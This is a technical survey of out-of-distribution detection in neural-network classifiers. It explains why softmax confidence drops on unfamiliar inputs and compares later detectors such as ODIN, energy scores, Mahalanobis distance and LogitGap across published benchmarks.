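For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on ten equally common classes, the best prediction that ignores the input gives each class a probability of 10%. Confidence therefore falls as the classifier's outputs move towards that prediction, and the baseline uses low confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs.

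Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets with these three losses. They used convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, skin images from another country and reviews by new customers. Most of these were examples of covariate shift, so they still had a correct answer.

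To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. The average distance between the network's outputs and the blind guess tended to shrink as this score rose, across all three losses and both kinds of network.

The evidence is weaker for the reviews. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the blind guess. The measure of unfamiliarity also has a limit, which they acknowledge. A set containing only one kind of training image would score as unfamiliar, though the network should handle it well.

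The drift is often incomplete. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, far above the roughly 10% of a blind guess.

### Why shrinking outputs are not enough

When a classifier's classes are equally common, a simpler explanation is that all the logits shrink towards zero. The probabilities then approach an even split, which is also the blind guess. Results from cross-entropy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

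The Gaussian loss can. For a correct value $y$, a predicted mean $\mu$ and a predicted spread $\sigma$, it is

$$L = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A small spread lowers the first term but increases the penalty for errors. Kang and colleagues trained a network with this loss to predict the value of a handwritten digit as a number. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common, the best guess without seeing the image is a mean of 4.5 and a spread of about 2.87. For a clear 6, a well-trained network should predict a mean near 6 and a much smaller spread.

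As Kang and colleagues rotated images of the digit 6 further, the predictions moved towards the blind guess, so the predicted spread grew. If all the outputs had merely shrunk towards zero, the spread would have shrunk too. This reasoning holds only if the network outputs the spread itself, as they describe. If it output the logarithm of the spread instead, a spread below 1 would have a negative logarithm, and shrinking that towards zero would increase the spread.

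### How the signal fades

A layer with weight matrix $W$ and offsets $b$, usually called biases, turns the activations $\phi$ it receives into

$$\phi_{\text{next}} = \text{ReLU}(W\phi + b)$$

The input affects the result only through $W\phi$, because the biases are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues measured three things in a four-layer network for MNIST and a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs.

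They first measured the size of $W\phi$. In the later layers, it fell as inputs became less familiar, and the drop was larger in deeper layers.

They then examined the directions of the activations to look for the cause. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest. Activations from familiar inputs lay mostly along the strong directions, but those from unfamiliar inputs lay increasingly outside them. Even an activation vector of normal length can therefore produce a weak response.

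Finally, they set $W\phi$ to zero in one of the last layers, so that the output depended only on the biases in that layer and the layers after it. The output was close to the best blind guess, both for a classifier and for a network trained with squared error. On an unfamiliar input, the output therefore depends largely on the biases, which training has set to produce something near the blind guess.

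Similar trends appeared in a 50-layer ImageNet network and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation fixes the length of the activations, but they can still point in directions that the next layer barely responds to.

A three-class example shows how the biases can largely determine the prediction on an unfamiliar input. Suppose a familiar input adds (4, 1, 0) to the logits and an unfamiliar one adds only a fraction of this. Suppose also that the biases alone would give predicted probabilities equal to the class frequencies.

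| Share of the signal that remains | Confidence, equally common classes | Confidence, classes with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.936 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.736 | 0.980 |
| 25% | 0.543 | 0.955 |
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.900 |

When some classes are much more common than others, even a complete return to the blind guess leaves confidence at 0.90. A familiar input from a rare class could score lower. If it added (0, 4, 1) to the logits, its confidence would be 0.72, and the baseline would rank it as less familiar than an input with no signal. Returning to the blind guess therefore helps the baseline most when the classes are about equally common.

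### A theorem with a condition

Kang and colleagues also proved a result about why signals from unfamiliar inputs might fade in deep networks. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow to separate two classes. The proof assumes that the inputs have a limited length, that a smaller network can separate the training data, and that training reaches the smallest weights that achieve a given margin.

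Under these assumptions, the weight matrices of a sufficiently deep and wide network are nearly rank one, so each responds almost entirely to a single direction. If the activations from unfamiliar inputs have only a small component along that direction in even one layer, the signal becomes very small there, and later layers can't restore it.

The published bound on the final output has an extra term that approaches a constant as the network gets deeper, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a small output. An earlier step in the proof contains a tighter term that shrinks to zero. For a 100-layer network with the unknown constants set to 1, the published term is about 1.005 and the tighter one is 0.1.

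A larger gap is that the theorem doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction. An unfamiliar input that lay along it would keep its signal. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs usually miss it, because training never optimised the network for them, and their measurements support this.

The limit on input length also keeps the theorem compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof, which concerns inputs that grow without limit.

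Rocha and colleagues likewise conclude that outputs can converge in some settings and grow without limit in others. They consider convergence more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurdly large one. This is a good reason for caution with networks that predict quantities, but it applies less to a classifier whose classes are equally common. Such a classifier's output converges to an even split between classes, which a threshold can easily flag.

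*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar result for tabular foundation models, which classify a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. Inputs far from the labelled rows all get nearly the same prediction, so the model is no more accurate on them than a constant answer would be. The proof assumes that the model gives all the labelled rows about equal weight when it classifies such an input. This assumption would fail for an input that strongly matched a few rows, even if it was unusual in other ways.

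### Learning when to abstain

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a network more cautious. In their example, a system earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class has an average reward of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each of the eleven possible actions, and chose the action with the highest prediction. For a clear photograph of a car, the ideal predictions are 1 for "automobile", −4 for every other class and 0 for abstaining. As the image becomes less familiar, the predictions for all ten classes drift towards −3.5, while the prediction for abstaining stays at 0, so the system abstains.

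This is further evidence against mere shrinkage, because the prediction for the correct class moves from 1, through zero, to a larger negative number.

On unfamiliar images, an ordinary classifier's probabilities drift towards an even split between the classes, but it still chooses the most probable class because it has no option to abstain. If it were right no more often than chance, it would lose 3.5 points per image on average. In tests on four image datasets, the classifier and the reward-predicting network earned similar rewards on familiar images. The reward-predicting network increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar, and came fairly close to an ideal system tuned on the unfamiliar data.

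The comparison omits an obvious alternative, an ordinary classifier with a fixed confidence threshold. If a classifier's confidence $p$ is accurate, answering has an expected reward of $p - 4(1-p)$, or $5p - 4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. The classifier could therefore abstain below 0.8 without seeing any unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues' ideal system does use a threshold, but it first recalibrates the probabilities on the unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore shows that an option to abstain is valuable, but it does not show, and Kang and colleagues did not claim, that predicting rewards is the best way to provide one.

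The rewards also have to make abstaining the best choice when the network has no information about the input. With ten equally common classes and a penalty of less than one ninth of a point for a wrong answer, guessing any class would earn a positive average reward, so the network would drift towards answering.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to the drift. When they altered MNIST digits with an adversarial attack, the classifier's outputs were further from the blind guess than for ordinary digits, and the activations were larger in every layer. They suggest that the attack makes an image align better with the network's weights.

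The other exception, which involved no attacker, came from a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its predictions drifted towards the blind guess when Kang and colleagues blurred the images. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the activations grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise was an unusually strong version of a familiar feature.

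### What the feature norm measures

If unfamiliar inputs produce weak features, the size of the feature vector should be a useful score. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this size is a kind of confidence. They measure it by adding up the absolute values of the activations instead of taking the Euclidean length.

In their argument, they replace every positive weight in the classifier with 1 and every other weight with −1. The toy network's features are (2, 1). Its first class has weights (1.5, 1), both positive, so the simplified logit is 2 + 1 = 3, the sum of the activations. The simplified logits for the other two classes are −1 and 1.

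No class can score above this sum, and a class reaches it when its weights are positive for every active feature. Park and colleagues show that training tends to make the correct class's weights positive for the active features. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the sum and the largest simplified logit narrowed during training.

This links feature size to confidence, but doesn't explain why unfamiliar inputs have smaller features or lower confidence. Park and colleagues have to assume that the simplified classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs before they can conclude that those inputs have smaller features.

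Their experiments with different labels are more informative. They trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 images and tested whether the size of the features could detect images from other datasets:

- When every image had the same label, training did not improve detection, because the network had no need to tell images apart.
- With random labels, the network learned to separate its own training images from unfamiliar ones, but this did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images.
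- With the real classes, detection also worked on new CIFAR-10 images.

Training a network to tell any groups of images apart strengthens its response to those images. It also strengthens the response to new images of the same kind, but only if the images within each group have something in common.

The simple sum had an average AUROC of 92.4% with a CIFAR-10 network but only 58.0% with an ImageNet network. Dividing the sum by the number of active features raised these figures to 94.9% and 92.3%. Familiar images activated fewer features than unfamiliar ones, but more strongly. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer, who found that familiar images had more activations at every level except the lowest. The ImageNet network had learned its features with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, so the 58.0% figure may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

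Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the feature norm from an earlier group of layers can be a better indicator of unfamiliar inputs than the norm from the last.

### Unfamiliar images with larger features

The assumption that unfamiliar images have smaller features fails for many large pretrained networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared ImageNet photographs with photographs from NINCO, a collection that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Across a range of networks, the NINCO photographs tended to have larger feature norms, though simple artificial images, such as a plain black square, often had small ones. Müller and Hein note that Park and colleagues' observations came mostly from simple networks that had been trained for a very long time.

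The difference matters for detectors that measure the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much familiar features vary in each direction. In one large network, Müller and Hein rescaled the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and left the familiar ones unchanged. Halving the vectors' length made the detector accept every unfamiliar image as familiar, and doubling it made the detector reject them all. That detector therefore treated weak features as a sign of familiarity, whereas the baseline needs them to be a sign of unfamiliarity.

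Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because a logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its class. It did in their CIFAR-10 test, with an AUROC of 88.3% against 59.7%. But over Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, the largest logit did worse, with an average FPR95 of 49.0% against 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. The features of these networks evidently contain information about unfamiliar images that the largest logit doesn't capture.

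The baseline's average FPR95 in the same tests was 52.7%, so it rejected nearly half of the unfamiliar images. Since unfamiliar photographs often have large feature norms in such networks, short feature vectors probably don't explain all of these rejections. In many cases, the features must instead have matched every class poorly.

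## Later detectors against the baseline, 2017 to 2026

Most later detectors leave the trained classifier alone and compute a different score from its logits or features. Some of them use information that the softmax discards. The logarithm of the confidence is the difference between two terms:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An equal increase in every logit cancels out, so confidence carries no information about the overall level of the logits. Two popular detectors keep the level by using only one of the terms. The maximum-logit score is the first term, $z_{\max}$, and the energy score is the second, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. (Papers usually define energy with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy. Here a higher score always means a more familiar input.)

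The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log confidence. For ten classes the two scores therefore never differ by more than 2.3, and they differ by less than 0.11 when confidence is above 0.9. Confidence itself can rank inputs very differently:

| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.73 | 10 | 10.3 |
| (3, −4, −4) | 0.998 | 3 | 3.0 |

The first input, which could be a photograph of a cat that looks like a dog, produces strong evidence for two classes. Its content is probably familiar, but the chosen label could easily be wrong. The second produces only weak evidence, all for one class. Confidence is useful for finding likely errors, because it is low when two classes have similar scores. Energy is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs with weak features, but it is poor at finding errors, because strong evidence for a second class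 raises it. For example, logits of (10, 0, 0) have an energy score of 10.0, slightly below that of (10, 9, 0).

*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives an example of two images from a CIFAR-100 network. The network classified the first correctly, with a confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 32.49. It ranked the correct class 27th for the second, which had a confidence of 0.998 and an energy score of 14.08. The difference in energy is much easier to see, but confidence and energy put the images in the same order, and detection depends only on the order.

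They interpret the energy score as a measure of how common similar inputs are under a density that the model implies. Ordinary training does nothing to make that density accurate, because cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities. In the toy network from the first section, adding (1, 1) to every class's weights would raise all three logits by 3 and the energy score from 4.07 to 7.07 without changing the loss. Only experiments can show whether the level of the logits separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

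### ODIN and very high temperatures

ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, still uses softmax confidence, but with a high temperature and a slightly altered image. It works in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute its confidence $S$ at temperature $T$.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x))$.
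3. Run the altered image through the network and compare its confidence, at the same temperature, with a threshold.

The second step is an adversarial attack in reverse, since it strengthens the network's answer. It raises $\log S$ by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. ODIN therefore raises the score more for images whose confidence responds strongly to small changes, and Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to respond more.

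The effect of a high temperature follows from the approximation $e^{z/T} \approx 1 + z/T$, which holds when $T$ is large. With $K$ classes and an average logit of $\bar{z}$,

$$S \approx \frac{1 + z_{\max}/T}{K(1 + \bar{z}/T)} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

The ranking then depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the average. This excess is 3.7 for (10, 9, 0) and 4.7 for (3, −4, −4), so the second input ranks higher at a high temperature, as it does under ordinary confidence. The energy score reversed the order only because the first input's logits have a much higher average.

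A reversal can also happen when the averages are equal. Logits of (6, 5, −11) and (4, −2, −2) both average zero and give confidences of 0.73 and 0.995, but the first input ranks higher at a high temperature and by maximum logit. Classifiers trained by gradient descent with weight decay tend to have average logits near zero, because each cross-entropy step changes the classes' final-layer weights by amounts that add up to zero, and weight decay shrinks whatever sum they started with. ODIN without its input change therefore ranks images almost exactly as the maximum logit does.

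ODIN's best-known result came from a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. It was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images cropped from Tiny ImageNet photographs. The share of these images accepted (FPR95) fell from 34.7% with the baseline to 4.3% with ODIN, using a temperature of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0012. A wide residual network improved less on the same images, from 38.9% to 23.4%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on whole photographs shrunk to size, the share fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

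Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset and tested on the rest. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but a detector in use has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. ODIN did much worse in later tests that tuned it on other classes.

### Distance from the class averages

The Mahalanobis score, introduced in the previous section, uses the features instead of the logits. Salehi and colleagues describe it in terms of Gaussians, one for each class. If $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all the classes share, the squared distance is

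$$M(h) = \min_k\, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 counts as one unit for a feature whose standard deviation on familiar inputs is 2, and as four units for a feature whose standard deviation is 0.5. The score can therefore respond to changes that the final layer ignores, but estimating the averages and the covariance requires training images.

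The Mahalanobis detector has two common refinements. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images together. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

### Better scores or better classifiers

By 2021, many methods for recognising unseen classes had far outperformed the baseline in published results. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked in *Open-Set Recognition* how much of the improvement came from better classifiers. They trained small convolutional networks on some of each dataset's classes, held out the rest, and compared accuracy on the known classes with the AUROC for detecting the held-out ones. The correlation between the two was 0.95 across three methods and several datasets.

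This figure partly reflects differences between datasets, since digits are easy to classify and to tell apart from unseen digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by using the same data throughout. They took networks of many designs trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,000 other classes from the full ImageNet collection. The correlation was 0.88 for the 1,000 classes most similar to the known ones and 0.63 for the 1,000 least similar. Among residual networks alone, it was at least 0.99 for both groups.

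They then trained the baseline's classifier for longer, with more varied image distortions, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. The table gives AUROCs. ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method at the time, learns for each class a point representing what that class is not, and trains on confusing artificial examples.

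| Known and unseen classes | Baseline as published | Baseline, better training | Maximum logit, better training | ARPL+CS as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers: 6 digits, 4 unseen | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10: 6 classes, 4 unseen | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10: 4 classes, with 50 from CIFAR-100 unseen | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet: 20 classes, 180 unseen | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
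| Average of six tests | 79.0% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 93.0% |

Better training added 13.9 points on average, and replacing confidence with the maximum logit added another 1.7. With the same training improvements, ARPL+CS's average rose to 94.5%, almost the same as the maximum logit's. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing well-trained new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

Accuracy may not be the direct cause, because the new training also changed the features. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share a 50-layer residual design but were trained differently. According to the summary in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the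 original training method, then fell slightly for methods that raise accuracy further by blending training images. No detector was best for every kind of training.

### Errors of every kind

Jaeger and colleagues compared thirteen scores on six datasets, counting any wrong answer as a failure. They tested ordinary images, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They averaged the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds, so a method's result also improves if it makes its classifier more accurate. The table gives some of their results for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate them to one another.

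| Training data and test inputs | Confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
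| House numbers, with some digits held out | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Wildlife photographs, with some species held out | 26.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% |

Confidence is the best detector in the first three rows, where the classifier could have classified the input correctly. On inputs from new classes, the best detector varies. These error rates are also higher because they are averaged over all thresholds, including those that accept nearly every input.

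Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. However, they used two versions of this baseline, one of which averages the probabilities over many random dropout settings, and the two sometimes differ greatly. On one shifted set of tissue slides, the transformer's error rate was 6.3% with plain confidence and 30.4% with dropout. The conclusion applies to the better version in each test, so a user would need to know which to choose.

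They also found that saturation, the rounding of high confidences to exactly 1, makes the baseline look worse than it is. With two classes and the usual 32-bit arithmetic, saturation occurs when the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. The problem was severe in the transformers, whose logits were often far apart. In a CIFAR-10 transformer, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Raising the temperature before the softmax also reduces the rounding. The maximum logit doesn't saturate this way, so comparisons at low precision can give it an advantage unrelated to how well it ranks inputs.

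### One benchmark for forty methods

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because researchers had been testing detectors on different datasets and sometimes tuning them on the test images. They ran about 40 methods on the same data and tuned them on separate images whose classes did not appear in the test. They also excluded the shrunken versions of two datasets that Liang and colleagues had used, because resizing left visible artefacts that made the images too easy to detect. The table gives AUROCs for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet.

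| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
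| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ReAct and ASH change the feature vector before computing an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, while ASH removes many of the small ones and rescales the rest. ASH is the best detector in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Both methods did much worse on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues replaced the residual network with a transformer.

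On far ImageNet images, ASH cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.8% with the baseline to 4.3%. The gains on near images were much smaller. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the baseline's near AUROC was 83.3%. Of the 19 other scores that require no retraining, only the baseline with a fitted temperature did better, at 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far images.

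Methods that change the training, such as LogitNorm, did best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they generally did no better than scores computed from an ordinary classifier. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, was more useful there. It raised the near AUROC of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%, but that of the baseline by only 1.5 points. The value of a new score therefore depends on how the classifier was trained.

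In all these results, only clean photographs count as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, drawings and other new versions of the known ImageNet classes to the familiar group, the baseline's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most other detectors also lost more than 10 points on near images. The detectors evidently respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

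### The standings in 2025 and 2026

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores across two main network designs, several training methods and four sets of small images. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets by distance using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then ranked the scores in each setting and identified the leading group, within which a statistical test found no significant differences.

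| Task | Leading scores, convolutional network | Leading scores, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Confidence and other scores based on probabilities | Confidence and other scores based on probabilities |
| Near datasets | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Far datasets | Scores based on class averages, class boundaries or nearby training images | Mostly scores that measure the part of the features outside the usual directions |

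This supports the baseline for errors and counts against it for distant datasets. It seems to disagree with OpenOOD about near datasets, where OpenOOD found that energy and the maximum logit had little or no advantage over the baseline. The two studies probably differ only in what they call near. The newer study's unfamiliar images were scenes, textures and house numbers, all of which Zhang and colleagues would call far.

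Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use eight measurements of neural collapse, without any unfamiliar images, to predict which scores would work for a new classifier. They fitted the predictor to one convolutional design and tested it on another. The best score on the predictor's shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. But for ImageNet networks and transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so there is still no general rule for choosing a detector.

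Researchers are still proposing new scores based on the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogitGap, the largest logit minus the average of the others. Apart from a constant factor, ODIN's temperature scaling approaches the same score as the temperature rises. A refined version of LogitGap uses only the $N$ largest logits, because the rest were similar for familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly added noise. It chooses $N$ using at most 100 familiar images and artificial unfamiliar examples made by mixing and distorting their features.

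Liang, Hou and colleagues report that LogitGap beat both confidence and the maximum logit with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The case for LogitGap rests on these experiments, because their theoretical arguments for it are flawed. They state a theorem that LogitGap never accepts more unfamiliar inputs than confidence does when confidence is computed at a temperature above $2(K-1)$. The theorem can't be true in general if both detectors accept the same share of familiar inputs. With three classes and a temperature of 5, logits of (5, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.58 and a LogitGap of 5, while (10.5, 10.5, 0) give 0.47 and 5.25. If the first input is familiar and the second is not, confidence ranks them correctly and LogitGap does not. They also argue that LogitGap's advantage grows with temperature, but the two scores rank inputs identically at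 very high temperatures.

The level of the logits can also cause a detector to make mistakes. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested scores on five networks that classify every point in a laser scan of a street. The scans contained objects that the networks had never learned, such as boxes, ladders and office chairs. The table gives the AUROCs for each network.

| Network | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
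|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | 26.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| LCPS, laser only | 78.8% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| LCPS, laser and cameras | 77.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Mask4Former3D, laser only | 79.4% | 76.4% | 70.8% |
| Mask4Former3D, laser and cameras | 70.4% | 60.4% | 47.3% |

Confidence did better than the other two scores in four of the five networks, but none of these results would be good enough for driving. The laser-only LCPS network had the fewest false alarms with confidence, and even there a threshold that caught 95% of the points on unknown objects also flagged 47% of the points on known ones. For P3Former, all three scores were worse than guessing. LIDO, a method trained to produce its own anomaly score from the features, reached an AUROC of 91.7% and reduced the false alarms to 33%.

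The hardest recent test on photographs came from mistakes in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 images for which they could name a specific class outside the 1,000. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, originally labeled as an electric ray.

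Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best combination was relative Mahalanobis++ with features from DINOv3, a very large network trained without labels, and it still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For a 50-layer residual network, the lowest FPR95 was 80.2%. A version of the Mahalanobis score led on six of the eight classifiers, but its lead over the next-best detector was only 2.1 points on the residual network and 2.8 on DINOv3.

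The difficulty comes partly from how the images were selected. Human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. The images also come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. With one strong classifier, the lowest FPR95 of any detector was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO, which researchers assembled from other sources.

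## The objection that confidence answers another question, 2025 to 2026

A classifier trained only on cars and trucks must label a dog as one or the other. Its confidence measures how clearly the picture favours one label over the other, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires determining whether either label fits. In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch makes confidence unreliable for detection and that no adjustment to the score can fix it. In the extended version, Li and colleagues call the use of ordinary classifiers as detectors "a wholly misspecified enterprise".

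They tested the example with a small convolutional network trained on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network was nearly as confident on dogs as on trucks, even when the picture plainly showed a dog. This is an easy case for the objection because telling cars from trucks takes few features, but the argument is general.

### What confidence leaves out

By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives class $k$ the probability

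$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the class's share of familiar inputs, $p(x \mid k)$ is the density of the input $x$ within that class, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is its density among all familiar inputs. Suppose cars and trucks are equally common.

| Input | Density among cars | Density among trucks | Confidence |
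|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 0.00002 | 0.00098 | 0.98 |

The dog is a thousand times rarer than the truck among familiar inputs, but that factor cancels and the confidence is the same.

The best possible detector would use the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. An ideal classifier's probabilities do not determine either density.

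Li and colleagues are therefore right that confidence and novelty are different quantities, but how well one can stand in for the other is an empirical question. Trained networks are not ideal classifiers, and unfamiliar photographs often produce weak or badly matched features, which lower confidence for reasons that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. The baseline does better than guessing, which it could not do if the two quantities were unrelated.

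Li and colleagues also object to the obvious repair, estimating $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ with a generative model. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density rises with $x$, so ranking inputs by $x$ is optimal and gives an AUROC of 92.1%. Ranking them by the exact familiar density gives 85.5%, because a low density also flags inputs near −2, where unfamiliar inputs almost never occur.

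The best score therefore depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are. Meinke and Hein's certified network does compare the two densities, but they had to fit the second to a collection of unfamiliar images.

### Mistakes in both directions

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the classifier's classes, such as a keyboard on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and showed that classifiers are much less confident about them than about other images of familiar classes. Scores based on the logits separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the standard 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

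Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did little better than guessing. Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. With the maximum logit, energy or entropy, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted was still above 60%. The table gives some of the individual results.

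| Model | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| 50-layer residual network | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Largest DINOv2 model | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

These error rates are high, but below the 95% that random scores would give. The logits carry some information about novelty in every row, and more in the strongest model.

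Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text. The same kinds of score accepted 95% to 96% of SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. (The paper's text puts the QNLI figure above 92%, but its table doesn't support that.)

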